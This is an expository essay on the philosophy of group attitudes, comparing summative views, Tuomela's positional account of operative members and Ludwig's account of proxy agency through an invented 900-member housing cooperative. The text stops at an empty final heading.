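# Who settles what a group thinks: operative members, proxies and delegated group attitudes

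## What it means for a few people to settle a group's view

Most organizations form and state their views through a few people. When a board of directors sets a company's policy, the policy belongs to the company and not only to the directors. A jury deliberates in private, and the verdict its foreperson announces is the jury's. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) says that a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and that the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. Philosophers use the term "group attitudes" for the beliefs, intentions, goals or official views that people ascribe to a group and not merely to its individual members.

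A few people often settle a group's view, but it is hard to explain how their attitude can be the whole group's, since a belief is ordinarily a state of one person's mind. When a company with ten thousand employees takes the view that its new product is safe, perhaps a dozen directors have considered the question. Most employees have no opinion, some have never heard of the product, and a few may think the directors are wrong. Yet newspapers report what the company believes, and customers sue the company over it.

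Few specialists accept that talk of a company's beliefs is only a useful fiction. *Collective Intentionality*, Deborah Tollefsen's overview of the field in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two main reasons. First, people hold organizations responsible for what they do, as the lawsuits against tobacco companies show, and it seems that nobody can be literally responsible for an act that they only metaphorically intended. Second, people predict and explain what organizations do by ascribing beliefs and intentions to them, with some success. Tollefsen treats both reasons only as initial evidence, since a false theory can also predict well. Rejecting the fiction view does not require believing in a group mind separate from its members. The ascriptions could be true because of facts about the members, and most of the dispute is about which facts.

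### Adding up what the members believe

The simplest proposal is the simple summative account, on which a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view in 1975, holding that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. For some groups this is clearly about right. One of the belief ascriptions that Broncano-Berrocal collects from the internet in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* is that almost half the Russian population believes it would struggle to survive without government assistance. Whether that is true depends only on how many Russians hold the belief.

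The views of committees and boards are harder to explain as the sum of their members' views. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued that a non-summative account, on which a group's belief does not consist in its members' having that same belief, comes closer to what people ordinarily mean when they ascribe beliefs to groups. Her objections to the summative view, which she developed over several later works, are that a belief shared by the members is neither sufficient nor necessary for a group belief.

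Suppose every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral, but nobody dares to say so. Few people would say that the department believes eating meat is immoral. A summativist can respond by requiring common knowledge, so that the members must also know that they share the belief. Gilbert's case of two committees is meant to defeat this revised view. In Tollefsen's telling, a company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess the new phone system, and by coincidence the two have exactly the same members. Every member believes that spandex is inappropriate for the office, and this is common knowledge among them. The Dress Code Committee may well believe that spandex is inappropriate, but the Phone Committee has no such belief. Since the members, their private opinions and their knowledge of one another's opinions are the same in both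 committees, something else must explain the difference.

Shokri, in *Group Belief*, gives a version with juries. The same panel of experts sits as the Modern Art Jury and the Classical Art Jury at a small-town competition, and one jury finds a piece worthy of an award while the other rejects it. The opposite verdicts make this version livelier, but also easier to explain away. "Worthy of a prize for modern art" and "worthy of a prize for classical art" are different claims, and one person can consistently believe the first and deny the second. The committee example avoids this problem because the claim about spandex is the same for both committees.

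A summativist can still reply to cases of this kind. Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, defends a member-based view of group knowledge by counting only what people know in virtue of their role in the group. The same person can then know something as a member of one committee and not as a member of the other. This is a good reply, but it makes the group's view depend partly on roles, when it was supposed to depend only on the members' opinions. It therefore needs an account of what it takes to hold a view in a role.

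Gilbert's other objection is that a group can have a belief that none of its members has. Tollefsen's example is a group of politicians who vote, under pressure from their constituents, to ban a procedure that none of them thinks the law should ban. Observers would probably judge what the group believes by its vote. Gilbert and Pilchman give a smaller case in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees for the same reason. When Fred comes along grumbling about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right about what the two of them think as a pair, whatever either privately thinks of the weather.

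Broncano-Berrocal thinks the real disagreement between summativists and non-summativists is whether a group can believe something that none of its members believes. Non-summativists say it can, while summativists hold that at least one member must share the belief. Non-summativists may still explain the group's belief by other facts about individuals, such as the members' willingness to commit themselves together. Broncano-Berrocal also warns against settling the matter by intuitions about cases alone. The earlier example, for instance, has no force against someone who would say only that the politicians voted for the ban, not that they *believe* in it.

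So far everyone in the group has counted equally, which leaves out the puzzling feature of boards and juries, that a few people can settle a group's view. Summative accounts can allow for this by counting only some members' beliefs. In Kallestrup's example, a university knows it faces a budget deficit although only its senior management has seen the figures. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela supplied the usual vocabulary in 1992. An operative member is one whose position gives them authority to settle the group's view on some matter. A non-operative member lacks that authority, and the others expect them to go along with the view once it is settled. Broncano-Berrocal uses this distinction to revise the summative account, so that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members do.

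Even that is too simple when some operative members' opinions count for more than others'. He imagines a group with ten operative members whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one point. Two experts believe the claim and eight non-experts disbelieve it. The experts win by ten points to eight, so the group believes the claim even though most of its operative members disbelieve it. Numbers matter even less in an example he adapts from the philosopher Brian Epstein. The Chief Justice of the US Supreme Court assigns one justice to write the opinion in a case, and another justice, who has no power to assign opinions, gives the same case to a colleague. Both of the chosen justices write and publish opinions, but only the one the Chief Justice chose has written an opinion of the Court.

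The puzzle therefore has two parts. A summativist who counts only operative members can accept that a few people settle the view of many. But no summativist can accept that those people settle it without believing it themselves.

### Believing and accepting

The second part depends on a distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Many later writers adopted the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's version of this distinction, and Gilbert and Pilchman quote his definitions. For Cohen, someone believes a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true when they think about the matter. They accept it if they have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true.

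Belief and acceptance often differ in ordinary life. A trial lawyer may believe that her client is guilty but not accept it in her closing argument. A scientist may accept an unproven hypothesis while designing a test of it. In Shokri's example, two friends are playing chess when one of them promotes a pawn, and they agree to use a captured black queen as a second white one. Both treat the piece as white for the rest of the game, though neither believes that it is white.

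Later writers have lengthened Cohen's contrast. Gilbert and Pilchman list six differences that are typical of the debate:

| | Acceptance | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Is it voluntary? | Yes | No |
| What does it aim at? | Usefulness | Truth |
| What shapes it? | Practical goals | Evidence |
| Should it fit with everything else one holds? | No | Yes |
| Does it depend on context? | Yes | No |
| Does it come in degrees? | No | Yes |

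Cohen's appeal to feelings is the weakest part of his distinction. Tuomela objects that the supposed feeling amounts to little more than the thought that the claim is true. Leslie Stevenson points to people who feel that a dead spouse is in the house while knowing that this is false. Most later versions of the distinction give feelings no central role, and the examples of the lawyer and the chess queen work without them.

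Cohen concluded that organizations accept premises and pursue goals but do not have beliefs, since nothing can stimulate an organization's feelings. Other philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by other routes. Gilbert and Pilchman resist it because a definition drawn from individual human beings may not fit groups. Whichever side is right, it looks much easier for a few people to accept something on behalf of many than to believe it for them, since a board can adopt a premise by majority vote but cannot vote anyone into a conviction. Calling the group's attitude acceptance still leaves a puzzle, however, because, as Gilbert and Pilchman observe, one person cannot accept something on another's behalf without special authorization. If a company merely accepts that its product is safe, we still have to explain what authorized the directors to accept it for everyone else.

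### A cooperative with 900 members

An invented housing cooperative makes it easier to compare the accounts on the same facts. The cooperative has 900 members in nine wards of 100. Each ward elects one delegate to a nine-person board, and a hired manager speaks for the board. The board votes 5 to 4 to sell a field the cooperative owns. It also adopts, as the cooperative's position, the claim that the field is unsafe for housing, though only two of the nine delegates personally believe this.

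The board has done two different kinds of thing here. Selling the field is a course of action, and five votes out of a membership of 900 were enough to choose it. The safety claim is about the ground, and it is true or false whatever the board resolves. An account that deals well with the sale may deal badly with the safety claim. The facts also raise four questions that people often run together:

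- What is the cooperative's attitude? It might intend to sell the field, and it might believe that the field is unsafe, or only accept it, or do neither because the board alone has a position.
- Who acts when the cooperative acts? If the manager tells a newspaper that the field is unsafe, the speaker could be the manager, the board, the cooperative, or in some sense all 900 members.
- Who answers for it? Suppose the ground turns out to be perfectly sound and the statement has cost a neighbour money. Somebody may owe the neighbour an apology or compensation, and it is not obvious who.
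- Do the members have reason to own it? A member whose delegate voted against the sale can grant that the cooperative has decided to sell and still wonder whether she should regard the decision as in any way hers.

These questions can have different answers even in simple cases, though a sentence like "The cooperative has decided to sell the field" seems to answer them all at once. When lawyers file for bankruptcy on a corporation's behalf, the corporation has filed, and the lawyers are not bankrupt. An employee can agree that his company made a promise without thinking he has any reason to support it.

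Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, separates the question of who acts from the question of who is responsible. A proxy is a person or group whose authorized act counts as the act of another, such as the foreperson who announces a jury's verdict. He holds that whoever authorizes a proxy's act is its author, provided that the proxy stays within the power granted. Authorization alone does not make every act of the proxy an act of the principal, for whom the proxy acts, and the principal is not automatically responsible for everything the proxy sets out to do in its name. We must also assess the proxy's own responsibility, because a proxy is an agent who makes decisions, not a tool. This account does not settle whether an outvoted member should think of the result as her own.

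Tuomela and Ludwig both write of "operative members", but they mean different sets of people. Tuomela means those with authority to settle the group's view, which on the question of the cooperative's field includes at most the nine delegates. Ludwig means anyone who has accepted membership and its rules, which could be all 900. From here on, "operative member" has Tuomela's sense, and "endorsing members" refers to the people Ludwig has in mind.

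## Tuomela's account: views accepted by members in positions of authority

Tuomela introduced operative members as part of his positional account of group beliefs. *Group beliefs* (Tuomela, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of belief that people ascribe to groups. A merely factual group belief depends only on how personal beliefs are spread among the members. If nearly everyone in a village thinks the winter will be hard, and they all know that the others think so, the village has such a belief, and a summative account can describe it. A normative group belief involves the group as a whole and commits every member to accept the view and keep accepting it. The positional account covers only normative group beliefs. Tuomela could therefore agree with Quinton about industrial workers and still deny that a government's view is a sum of personal opinions.

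### The four clauses

Tuomela published the analysis in 1992 and again in his book *The Importance of Us* (1995), and Tollefsen reproduces it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In plain words, a group believes a claim, in certain social and normative circumstances, if and only if it has operative members of whom the following is true:

1. While performing the tasks of their positions, and by exercising the group's authority system, they intentionally and jointly accept the claim as the view of the group. Because they have exercised the authority system in this way, they ought to go on accepting it.
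2. They mutually believe that they have done this.
3. Because of what they have done, the full-fledged and adequately informed non-operative members tend to accept the claim tacitly as members of the group, or at least ought to accept it.
4. There is a mutual belief in the group that the non-operative members stand in this relation to the claim.

The "social and normative circumstances" are the group's positions, the tasks that go with them and the rules that define both. The rules may be formal, like statutes, or rest on informal agreements. A company's charter or handbook often specifies who makes decisions and how, and these rules make up its authority system. Tuomela points out that the rules of a typical corporation require certain people to set its goals and accept views for it, so a director who accepts a view for the company is doing her job.

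Because Tuomela's account refers to positions, it can explain Gilbert's case of two committees with the same members. The members can accept that spandex is inappropriate as holders of seats on the Dress Code Committee, but their seats on the Phone Committee give them no task that concerns clothes. Similarly, five of the housing cooperative's delegates settle nothing by agreeing over dinner that the field should go, even though their votes would carry the motion at a board meeting.

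Joint acceptance, as Tollefsen explains it, means that each operative member accepts the claim as the group's view and that all of them know this. Mutual belief means roughly that each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. If the nine delegates vote by post and the secretary falls ill before opening the envelopes, none of them yet takes the cooperative to have a view, and on Tuomela's analysis it has none. Once the delegates have adopted a view, they ought to keep accepting it. If three of them later change their minds, the cooperative's position stays the same until the board exercises its authority again.

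The clause about everyone else is weak. It covers only adequately informed members, so an employee who has never heard of a resolution is no counterexample. It is met if those members tend to accept the view, or if they merely ought to. A company could therefore have a view that every worker on its assembly line rejects, as long as the workers ought to accept it when they act as employees.

The mutual belief required by clause 4 is harder to achieve in a large organization. If Tuomela meant that members must have beliefs about each particular view, few of a big company's views would qualify, because most employees have never considered them. The clause is much easier to satisfy if a general belief is enough, such as the belief that employees should go along with whatever the directors properly decide. That reading suits his purpose, since he wanted an account that covered corporations as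 well as the small, informal groups that he thought Gilbert's theory fitted best.

Joint acceptance does not in itself require a special class of members. Hakli and Negri's *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs* presents a formal proof system for a logic of acceptance, and adds rules for operative members, or "legislators", only as an extension. A reading circle of six people can accept a view together without such rules. The authority system allows some people's acceptance to count for the others.

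### Holding a view in a position

Tuomela explains what it takes to hold a view in a role, which Kallestrup's defence of summativism did not. A positional view is one that a person has as the holder of a position, or has accepted as a basis for carrying out its tasks. A director holds the positional view that a market is worth entering if she budgets, hires and argues on that basis when acting as a director, whatever she privately thinks about the market.

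Tuomela sometimes calls these views "positional beliefs", but he holds that they are strictly acceptances, which can differ greatly from what the person believes. In one of Tollefsen's illustrations, directors who personally think it wrong for the company to dismiss 10,000 employees may still accept the opposite as the company's view and act on it. Their reasons for accepting it need not bear on whether it is true, and they may even know that it is false. Jennifer Lackey and others object that this makes it too hard for a group to lie.

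### Members who lose the vote

The distinction between personal and positional views explains how a member can vote against a proposal and then accept it. In *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper*, a reply to a critic of his 2013 book *Social Ontology*, Tuomela imagines some friends who form a group to go to the opera. At first the group's goal is also what each of them wants. Then they admit new members and disagree about which performance to see, so they take a vote. Everyone goes along with the result because they are collectively committed to the goal they agreed on.

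Tuomela uses "ethos" for a group's central goals and views. He says that when a member's personal attitudes conflict with those she holds as a member, the latter ought to prevail while she is acting as a member. She can still personally disagree with what the group chose.

On this account, the four delegates who voted against selling the field can accept the sale as the cooperative's decision without coming to like it. The case is harder if one of them refuses and tells the buyer that the cooperative has decided nothing. If joint acceptance requires each operative member's acceptance, her refusal leaves the cooperative without a decision, which cannot be right when its rules require only a majority. Tuomela could reply that by taking part in the vote she accepted its result in advance, so the cooperative has decided and she is failing to do what she ought to do. But this reply does not work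 for a delegate who stayed away from the meeting in protest. If the board had a quorum, it decided without her, and the rules, rather than her acceptance, seem to make the decision the cooperative's.

Tuomela also describes an ideal case in which members set their private desires aside completely and so are not tempted to defect. He uses "we-mode" for thinking and acting fully as a group member, for the group's reasons, and "I-mode" for acting as a private person. Seumas Miller, who reviewed *Social Ontology* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that a model in which defection is not an option is either incomplete or describes people without genuine autonomy. The positional analysis avoids this problem because it requires only that operative members *ought* to go on accepting the group's views, so a delegate can still consider defying the board and do it.

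### Why the other members ought to accept the view

Non-operative members have not exercised any authority on the matter, so it is not obvious why they ought to accept the result. In the 1992 paper Tuomela says that when members or their representatives, acting in the right positions, jointly accept a view, they in a sense commit everyone in the group. This is easy to understand in a voluntary association, where members joined under rules that let a board decide certain things and so ought, as members, to treat the board's decisions as settled.

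This "ought" is limited. A chess player ought to move her bishops diagonally, but only because she is playing chess, and the rules do not cover whether she should keep playing. Similarly, a member of the cooperative ought to accept the sale as a member, but it does not follow that the sale is wise or fair, or that she should remain a member.

Miller's review raises a more basic challenge. He argues that Tuomela uses "commitment" in two senses. In the first, an intention commits a person in that, just before she acts, she can no longer revise it. People who intend something jointly have commitments of this kind. In the second, a commitment is an obligation to the others. Tuomela needs such obligations, but Miller argues that they do not follow from a joint intention. Tuomela also explains collective acceptance by the members' explicit or implicit agreement. Miller replies that agreements are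 a kind of promise, and that promises bind people only where there are already norms about keeping them. Tuomela appeals to conventions at this point, but people can have joint intentions without any convention.

The challenge is serious for a theory that aims to derive obligations from people's thinking and acting together. It is less serious for the positional account of a housing cooperative, because the members have agreed to written rules, and the law and ordinary morality already give agreements their force. We can therefore explain why these members have this obligation without explaining where obligations come from in the first place.

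It is a greater problem for groups whose members never agreed to the arrangement. According to Miller, *Social Ontology* extends Tuomela's earlier analyses to hierarchical, "non-democratic" groups and organizations. The four clauses allow this, because Tuomela does not require that members elect the operative members or approve the authority system. Suppose a regulator dismisses the cooperative's board and appoints an administrator. If the rules in force give her office the power to sell land, then she is the only operative member on that question, and her decision is the cooperative's. The phrase "jointly accept" doesn't fit a single person well, but that seems easy to fix.

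A ministry that gives orders without holding any position in the cooperative is a different case. Taken literally, the analysis makes the ministry's wish the cooperative's view only when somebody who holds a position inside has accepted it. Under either arrangement, the informed members ought to go along with the decision in the sense that the rules in force tell them to. This obligation can't be explained, as it was for the opera group, by a commitment to a goal that the members had agreed on. The positional account may still identify the group's view correctly, but it gives the members no reason of their own to stand by it.

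### Is the analysis circular?

Tollefsen argued in 2002 that Tuomela's analysis is circular because of the phrase "the view of the group" in clause 1. A view is ordinarily an opinion or belief. If that is what it means here, the analysis amounts to the uninformative statement that a group believes a claim when its operative members accept the claim as what the group believes.

According to Tollefsen, Tuomela replies that he is stating the conditions under which it is true to ascribe a belief to a group, not analysing the concept of group belief, and that circularity need not be vicious in that project. For comparison, two people are married, roughly, if they both consent to be married and an official with the right powers pronounces them married. This is useless as a definition of marriage, since the word "married" appears in the conditions, but it still tells a couple what has to happen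 for them to be married. Likewise, someone who wonders how nine people can settle the view of 900 already has some idea of what it is for a group to have a view, and wants to know what the nine have to do. The reply seems good enough for that purpose.

Tollefsen's next point is harder to answer. If Tuomela has found only one arrangement of people's attitudes that makes an ascription true, other arrangements might do so too. He himself describes both normative and merely factual group beliefs. Suppose General Motors and the Federal Reserve both believe that interest rates should be cut, but General Motors has a normative group belief and the Federal Reserve a merely factual one. It is then unclear what they have in common that makes this the same belief, or what makes either arrangement a belief at all. She concludes that such accounts describe, at most, ways groups can come to have attitudes,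 and do not explain what a group attitude is.

Rewording clause 1 might remove the circle. A positional view is something a person accepts as a basis for the tasks of a position, so the clause could require operative members to accept the claim as a basis for what members do in their positions, without mentioning the group's view. The reworded clause would no longer suggest that the group has a belief. Tuomela could probably allow that, because Tollefsen lists Tuomela's work from 2000 among the accounts on which groups can accept claims but cannot believe them.

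### Attributed attitudes and real agents

Tuomela's later work gives a fuller account of what a group attitude is. In his *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper*, he describes a group agent as fundamentally a structure of positions, often a legal one. Each position gives its holder tasks they ought to perform and rights to do certain things. A corporation can act only through the people who fill its positions, so it cannot act if every position is empty.

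People's thoughts and wishes are about things, a feature philosophers call intentionality. Tuomela calls human intentionality intrinsic because it has a biological basis. A group has no intrinsic intentionality, and in his view its members' purely personal thoughts cannot supply it. A group has attitudes only because its members attribute attitudes to it, and he calls these attitudes extrinsic. He compares the members to actors in a play. Actors need minds of their own to play their parts, but the states of mind they act out come from a script and belong to the roles. Similarly, delegates who act as delegates may take their aims and views from the group's ethos.

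This account makes the circle that Tollefsen found less surprising. A group has a view because its members accept it as the group's view, just as a banknote is money because people accept it as money. Attribution is arbitrary only in the sense that the members could have arrived at a different result. Tuomela says that it still has to meet the surrounding culture's linguistic and conceptual criteria, and its normal criteria for judging attitudes by actions. Presumably a board that declared a field unsafe for housing and then built houses on it would give people grounds to doubt that this was ever its position.

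Tuomela doubts that even attributed attitudes can always form a unified mind, partly because of the discursive dilemma, which Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss in *Group Agency* (2011). Majority votes on logically connected questions can commit a group to inconsistent answers even when every voter is consistent. One majority of the cooperative's board might hold that the field is contaminated, another that contaminated land is unsafe, and a third that the field is safe. Members can then at best compromise on what to attribute to the group.

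Michael Schmitz objected that on this account group agents are not real. Tuomela replies that only their intentional features, such as wants and beliefs, are fictitious. He admits that in *Social Ontology* he sometimes called all group agents fictitious, but explains that he meant only that they all have some fictitious features. In his view, groups are causally real, since they bring about results in the world through members who act as members.

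Schmitz also argued that a fictitious agent could not cause things by intending them. Tuomela answers that when members bring something about while acting as members, in accordance with the group's ethos and attributed attitudes, we can regard the group as having caused it intentionally, though only in the extrinsic sense. In a note he cites Strand (2012), who argues that the members control their actions causally, while the group "non-causally filters" for actions of a certain kind. This suggests that when the lawyers draw up the contract for the field, the board's decision explains why it is a contract of sale and not a lease.

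Schmitz has a simpler proposal, on which a company's plans, such as Apple's, are nothing more than the plans its officers have when they act as officers. Tuomela thinks this is close to his own view but incomplete, because the officers' plans are proposals for what the company should plan, and different officers' proposals may conflict. The company has a plan only when some attribution of a plan to it has emerged from these proposals.

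Miller calls Tuomela's position "inherently unstable". Tuomela accepts the common-sense view that human intentions are real mental states, not merely useful constructions. Miller argues that if a group's intentions *are* merely constructions, then arguably they are not intentions at all. He also asks how the reasoning people attribute to a group connects with its members' own reasoning. Tuomela says that the group's intentions supervene on the members', meaning that the group's intention cannot change unless at least some members change what they intend as members. Miller thinks this labels the problem without solving it. He would give up the "as if" agent and keep only individuals, each with an end that depends on the others having it too.

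Tuomela can accept part of this criticism, as he already thinks that groups accept claims without believing them. Something can also have effects without intrinsically being what people treat it as. For example, the captured black queen in Shokri's chess game is not white, but it can still give checkmate as a white queen. Miller's alternative would also keep much of the positional account, including the positions, the rules and acceptance by people in authority.

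The charge of instability is strongest on the question of responsibility, which gave Tollefsen one of her reasons against the fiction view. In a later article with a co-author, Tuomela (2016) assumes that some groups act intentionally and are therefore responsible for what they do, while granting that they lack intrinsic mental states. His position requires attributed intentions to be enough for responsibility. The causal reality of groups does not establish this, because storms are also causally real and nobody holds them responsible.

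### The sale and the safety claim

The positional account fits the sale of the field well. The cooperative's rules give the board power over its land, the board votes, and all nine delegates, including the four who voted against the sale, treat the matter as decided and know that the others do. Members who have read the notice then ought, as members, to treat the field as sold or about to be. If the cooperative has a gardening committee, it should not promise anyone a plot there for next spring. Tuomela's analysis is about beliefs, but he has the same people set the group's goals, so it extends naturally to a decision to sell.

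On this account, the safety claim is just as clearly the cooperative's view, because the delegates adopted it in their positions and under the rules. Most of them do not believe it, but it would be the cooperative's view even if none of the nine did. A member who helps at the cooperative's stall at a local fair should not tell visitors on its behalf that the ground is fine, although she may say so to her friends.

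Shokri would deny that the cooperative believes the claim. On Shokri's account, a group believes something only if a sufficient majority of its members believe it in light of considerations tied to the group, and believe that most of the others do too. Few of the 900 members are likely to have thought about the subsoil. Shokri describes Tuomela's and Gilbert's accounts as "conative", meaning that they rest on members' will rather than on what members take to be true. That description fits the board's vote on the safety claim.

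Tuomela's *Group knowledge analyzed* (2004) separates knowledge of natural matters from what he calls constitutive knowledge, which concerns social and especially institutional matters. Justification is purely social only in the constitutive case. It is an institutional fact that the field is for sale, and the board makes it true by accepting it in the proper way. Whether the ground is safe to build on is a natural matter. The board's vote can settle the cooperative's position on it and oblige members to act on that position when they act for the cooperative, but the vote is not evidence about the ground. A soil engineer among the members who has tested the field and found it sound has no reason to change her mind because of the vote.

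## Ludwig's account: a proxy's act as the last step of everyone's act

Ludwig's 2014 article *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* discusses a November 2007 announcement by Dana Perino, the White House spokesperson, that the President was concerned about arrests in Russia. Nobody took the concern to be Perino's. A newspaper could report that the President had expressed concern, although he had said nothing to the reporters himself. It could also report that the White House had expressed concern, although most of its staff had probably done nothing about Russia that week.

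The report about the White House is a problem for Ludwig because he had already argued, in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics* (2007), that a group does something only if every member contributes. On this account, when two people paint a house together, there is one event, the painting, and each of them is an agent of it, even if one does the walls and the other only the window frames. The sentence "They painted the house" can be true without any third agent made up of the pair.

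Ludwig later extended the account to institutions. The philosopher Michael Bratman, reviewing Ludwig's 2017 book *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, gives the example that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation is constitutional. For Ludwig, this means that there was an event whose agents were all the members of the Court at the time and nobody else, and that this event was a ruling to that effect. The analysis is controversial even for cases that don't involve proxies. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017), Ludwig answers three counterexamples from Himmelreich.

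Delegation looks like a much more common counterexample. On Tuomela's analysis, the operative members settle a matter, and it is enough that the others ought to go along. Directors can close a factory while one of the company's machinists is asleep and another is telling everyone that it must stay open. If the company has closed the factory and neither machinist helped to close it, then a group can act without a contribution from every member.

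Ludwig could concede this and still reject group agents because, as he points out, a few people acting in roles that others accept would be enough to explain how the company acts, without any further agent. But the concession would make the group's agency partly independent of its members, as many people already think a corporation's is. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), also by Ludwig, opens with this popular view that an organization's agency does not depend on the successive people who fill its posts, and argues for a more modest account. He therefore tries to show that the sleeping machinist and the angry one did contribute.

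### Rules that make new things possible

The argument starts with kinds of action that nobody can perform by accident. Some, such as searching, are defined by a goal. Searching means acting with the intention of finding something, so people who come across their lost keys by chance have not searched for them. Others, such as walking, singing or dancing the tango, are defined by a pattern that someone carries out on purpose.

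Tic-tac-toe takes two people. Two people who have never heard of the game might happen to take turns drawing crosses and noughts in a grid and produce exactly the marks that players would, but they would not have played tic-tac-toe. To play, they must produce the pattern intentionally and together, with each trying to win. Ludwig explains "together" by what he calls we-intentions. A person has a we-intention when she intends to do her part in a plan she shares with others, rather than only to do something herself.

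This explains constitutive rules. John Searle, who made the term familiar, distinguished them from regulative rules, which govern something people could do anyway. People can drive without keeping to the right, and they held meetings before *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American manual of meeting procedure, but nobody could play chess without its rules. Ludwig explains how following a rule can create the activity it governs by separating the pattern of behavior from the requirement that people follow it intentionally. The pattern of moves can be described without mentioning chess, and playing chess is carrying out that pattern intentionally. A regulative rule can become constitutive in the same way. If we define a parliamentary meeting as one that follows *Robert's Rules*, people who ignore the manual may still be holding a meeting, but not a parliamentary one.

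Rules of this kind give people a second way to be agents of an event. Usually a person brings something about by causing it, but she can also do something that makes up part of the event, which Ludwig calls constitutive agency. Painting a wall blue is colouring the wall, rather than causing it to be coloured as a later effect. When the police surround a house, each officer in the ring is one of the agents of the surrounding just by standing there, even if she does nothing else all night.

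The last idea the account needs is the status function, a role that something can play only because the people concerned accept that it has that role. The rules of chess specify how a king moves, but not which piece of wood is the king, so the players have to settle on the same one. Banknotes, royal seals and national borders also have status functions. Ludwig calls the role a status role when it belongs to a person who has to use her own judgment and skill to fill it, such as a goalkeeper or a professor. Normally the holder is one of the people who accept that she has it. Prisoners of war are an exception, since their captors impose the position on them and enforce its rules whether the prisoners accept them or not.

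### How the spokesperson completes the act

In the simplest case, a spokesperson works for a small group that has agreed unanimously on a message and on who will deliver it. Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, treats this as a coordination problem. The group wants to commit itself publicly to something, and its audience wants to know which of the many things its members say is the commitment. The members could take turns reading the statement aloud, one word each, but it is much easier to choose one person and let the audience know that what she says in that capacity is the group's statement.

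The group must have authorized the speaker and her message, and the audience must be able to recognize when she is speaking in her role. The arrangement does not have to be written down, or even legal. The Paris mob, for example, appointed a spokesperson to negotiate with the governor of the Bastille.

When the arrangement is in place, the spokesperson's utterance has a status function, as a banknote does. It is the group's announcement because the parties accept it as one, and it could not be one without the group's authorization. Everyone who took part in authorizing it therefore helped make it an announcement, much as each officer in the ring helps surround the house. The members are constitutive agents of the announcement, and they also helped cause it by choosing the speaker and her message. Ludwig concludes that the spokesperson "merely takes the last step." On this account, if the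 White House announced its concern, Perino finished an act that others began when they gave her the job and the message.

Ordinary language can hide this structure, because we sometimes use one verb for the proxy's part and for the whole act. Ludwig's examples are easier to understand side by side:

| What the proxy does | What the principal does |
|---|---|
| The Senate ratifies a treaty | The United States enters into it |
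| An attorney signs papers at a closing | The client sells a house |
| An attorney files bankruptcy papers | The client files for bankruptcy |
| A spokesperson announces a layoff | The company announces a layoff |

The first three rows use different descriptions, and nobody thinks the attorney has sold her own house. In the last row, "announces" appears twice with different meanings. The spokesperson announces the layoff *on behalf of* the company. She does not present herself as believing what she says, and if it is false, people blame the company, not her.

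Some verbs apply only to the proxy. Ludwig holds that citizens are agents of the arrests their police officers make, but only the officers arrest anyone. Likewise, people who elect legislators are agents of the laws that result, though they do not vote on bills. Ludwig claims only that the machinist is one of the agents of the factory's closure. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, and the fact that the machinist never voted for the closure is not an objection to it.

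Jennifer Lackey objects to the requirement that the audience accept the arrangement. A sexist audience or sexist officers might ignore a police department's spokesperson because she is a woman, but she would still be the spokesperson. Ludwig replies that the officers know their chief had the power to appoint her, so they are failing to cooperate with someone whose role they recognize. Her role also depends on the legal system behind the police department, and so on a much larger community than the station and its audience. This reply works well for a police department but less well for a new or informal group with no legal system behind it, where a dispute over recognition can leave it unclear who speaks for the group.

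Another worry is that if people are agents of an announcement because their acceptance helps to make it one, the reporters in the briefing room seem to be agents of it too. Ludwig can reply that the reporters accept that Perino speaks for somebody else, while the members accept that she speaks for them. In chess, both players' acceptance of the rules makes every move possible, but only one player makes each move. This answer works as long as authorizing a proxy clearly differs from merely accepting that she has the role.

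### Delegated tasks and appointed guardians

Asking someone to do a job is not enough to make her a proxy. If a family decides that the eldest son will mow the lawn, only he mows it. Ludwig notes that many ordinary verbs describe something a person has to do without another agent's help. For example, you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it. The son's act does not count as the family's, though their request may be part of why the grass is short and the mowing may be part of their shared plan for the weekend.

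A stranger who mowed the family's lawn would still cut the grass, but a stranger could not sell their house by signing the contract of sale. When a landlord sells a property through an estate agent, one of the cases Garcia-Godinez uses to introduce proxy agency, the agent's signature is effective only because the landlord gave the agent the power to sign. The same employee can do work that needs such authorization to take effect and work that doesn't, as a company secretary does when she signs a lease and files the minutes.

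Acting in another's name is not enough to make someone a proxy either. A court may appoint a guardian to manage a child's money, and everyone concerned may accept that the guardian acts for the child. But the child did not authorize her, even indirectly, so Ludwig denies that she is the child's proxy. He cites how people talk: if I give someone a power of attorney and she sells my shares, we say that I sold them, but if a guardian sells a child's shares, we say that she acted for the child, not that the child sold them. Ludwig treats class actions the same way. In the United States, a lawsuit can represent everyone in a similar position who does not opt out, including people who have never heard of it. On his account, those people are not acting through the person who brings the suit.

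For Ludwig, then, a proxy's acts are the members' acts only if the members have authorized her, at least indirectly. A representative whom the law imposes on people does not make them agents of what she does, even if the law allows her to act in their name. So Ludwig has to find an authorization from every member of every group that acts through proxies, including companies with thousands of employees.

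### Members who voted no

Dissenters are the easiest case. Ludwig treats a vote as a joint act in which people decide what their position will be. When the procedure allows dissent, a member who votes against the motion contributes to the decision as much as one who votes for it, just as the losing player's moves are part of the game. She accepts the procedure and so is committed to abide by its result, provided the others are committed too.

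Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented from the 1896 ruling, and Ludwig can say that Harlan took part by voting against it. Justice David Brewer is a harder test for Ludwig's account because he took no part in the case. If Brewer was an agent of the ruling, it can only be because he had accepted a seat on the Court and its rules for deciding cases. For him, as for the sleeping machinist, the argument depends entirely on what people do when they accept a position.

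### What the group does on purpose

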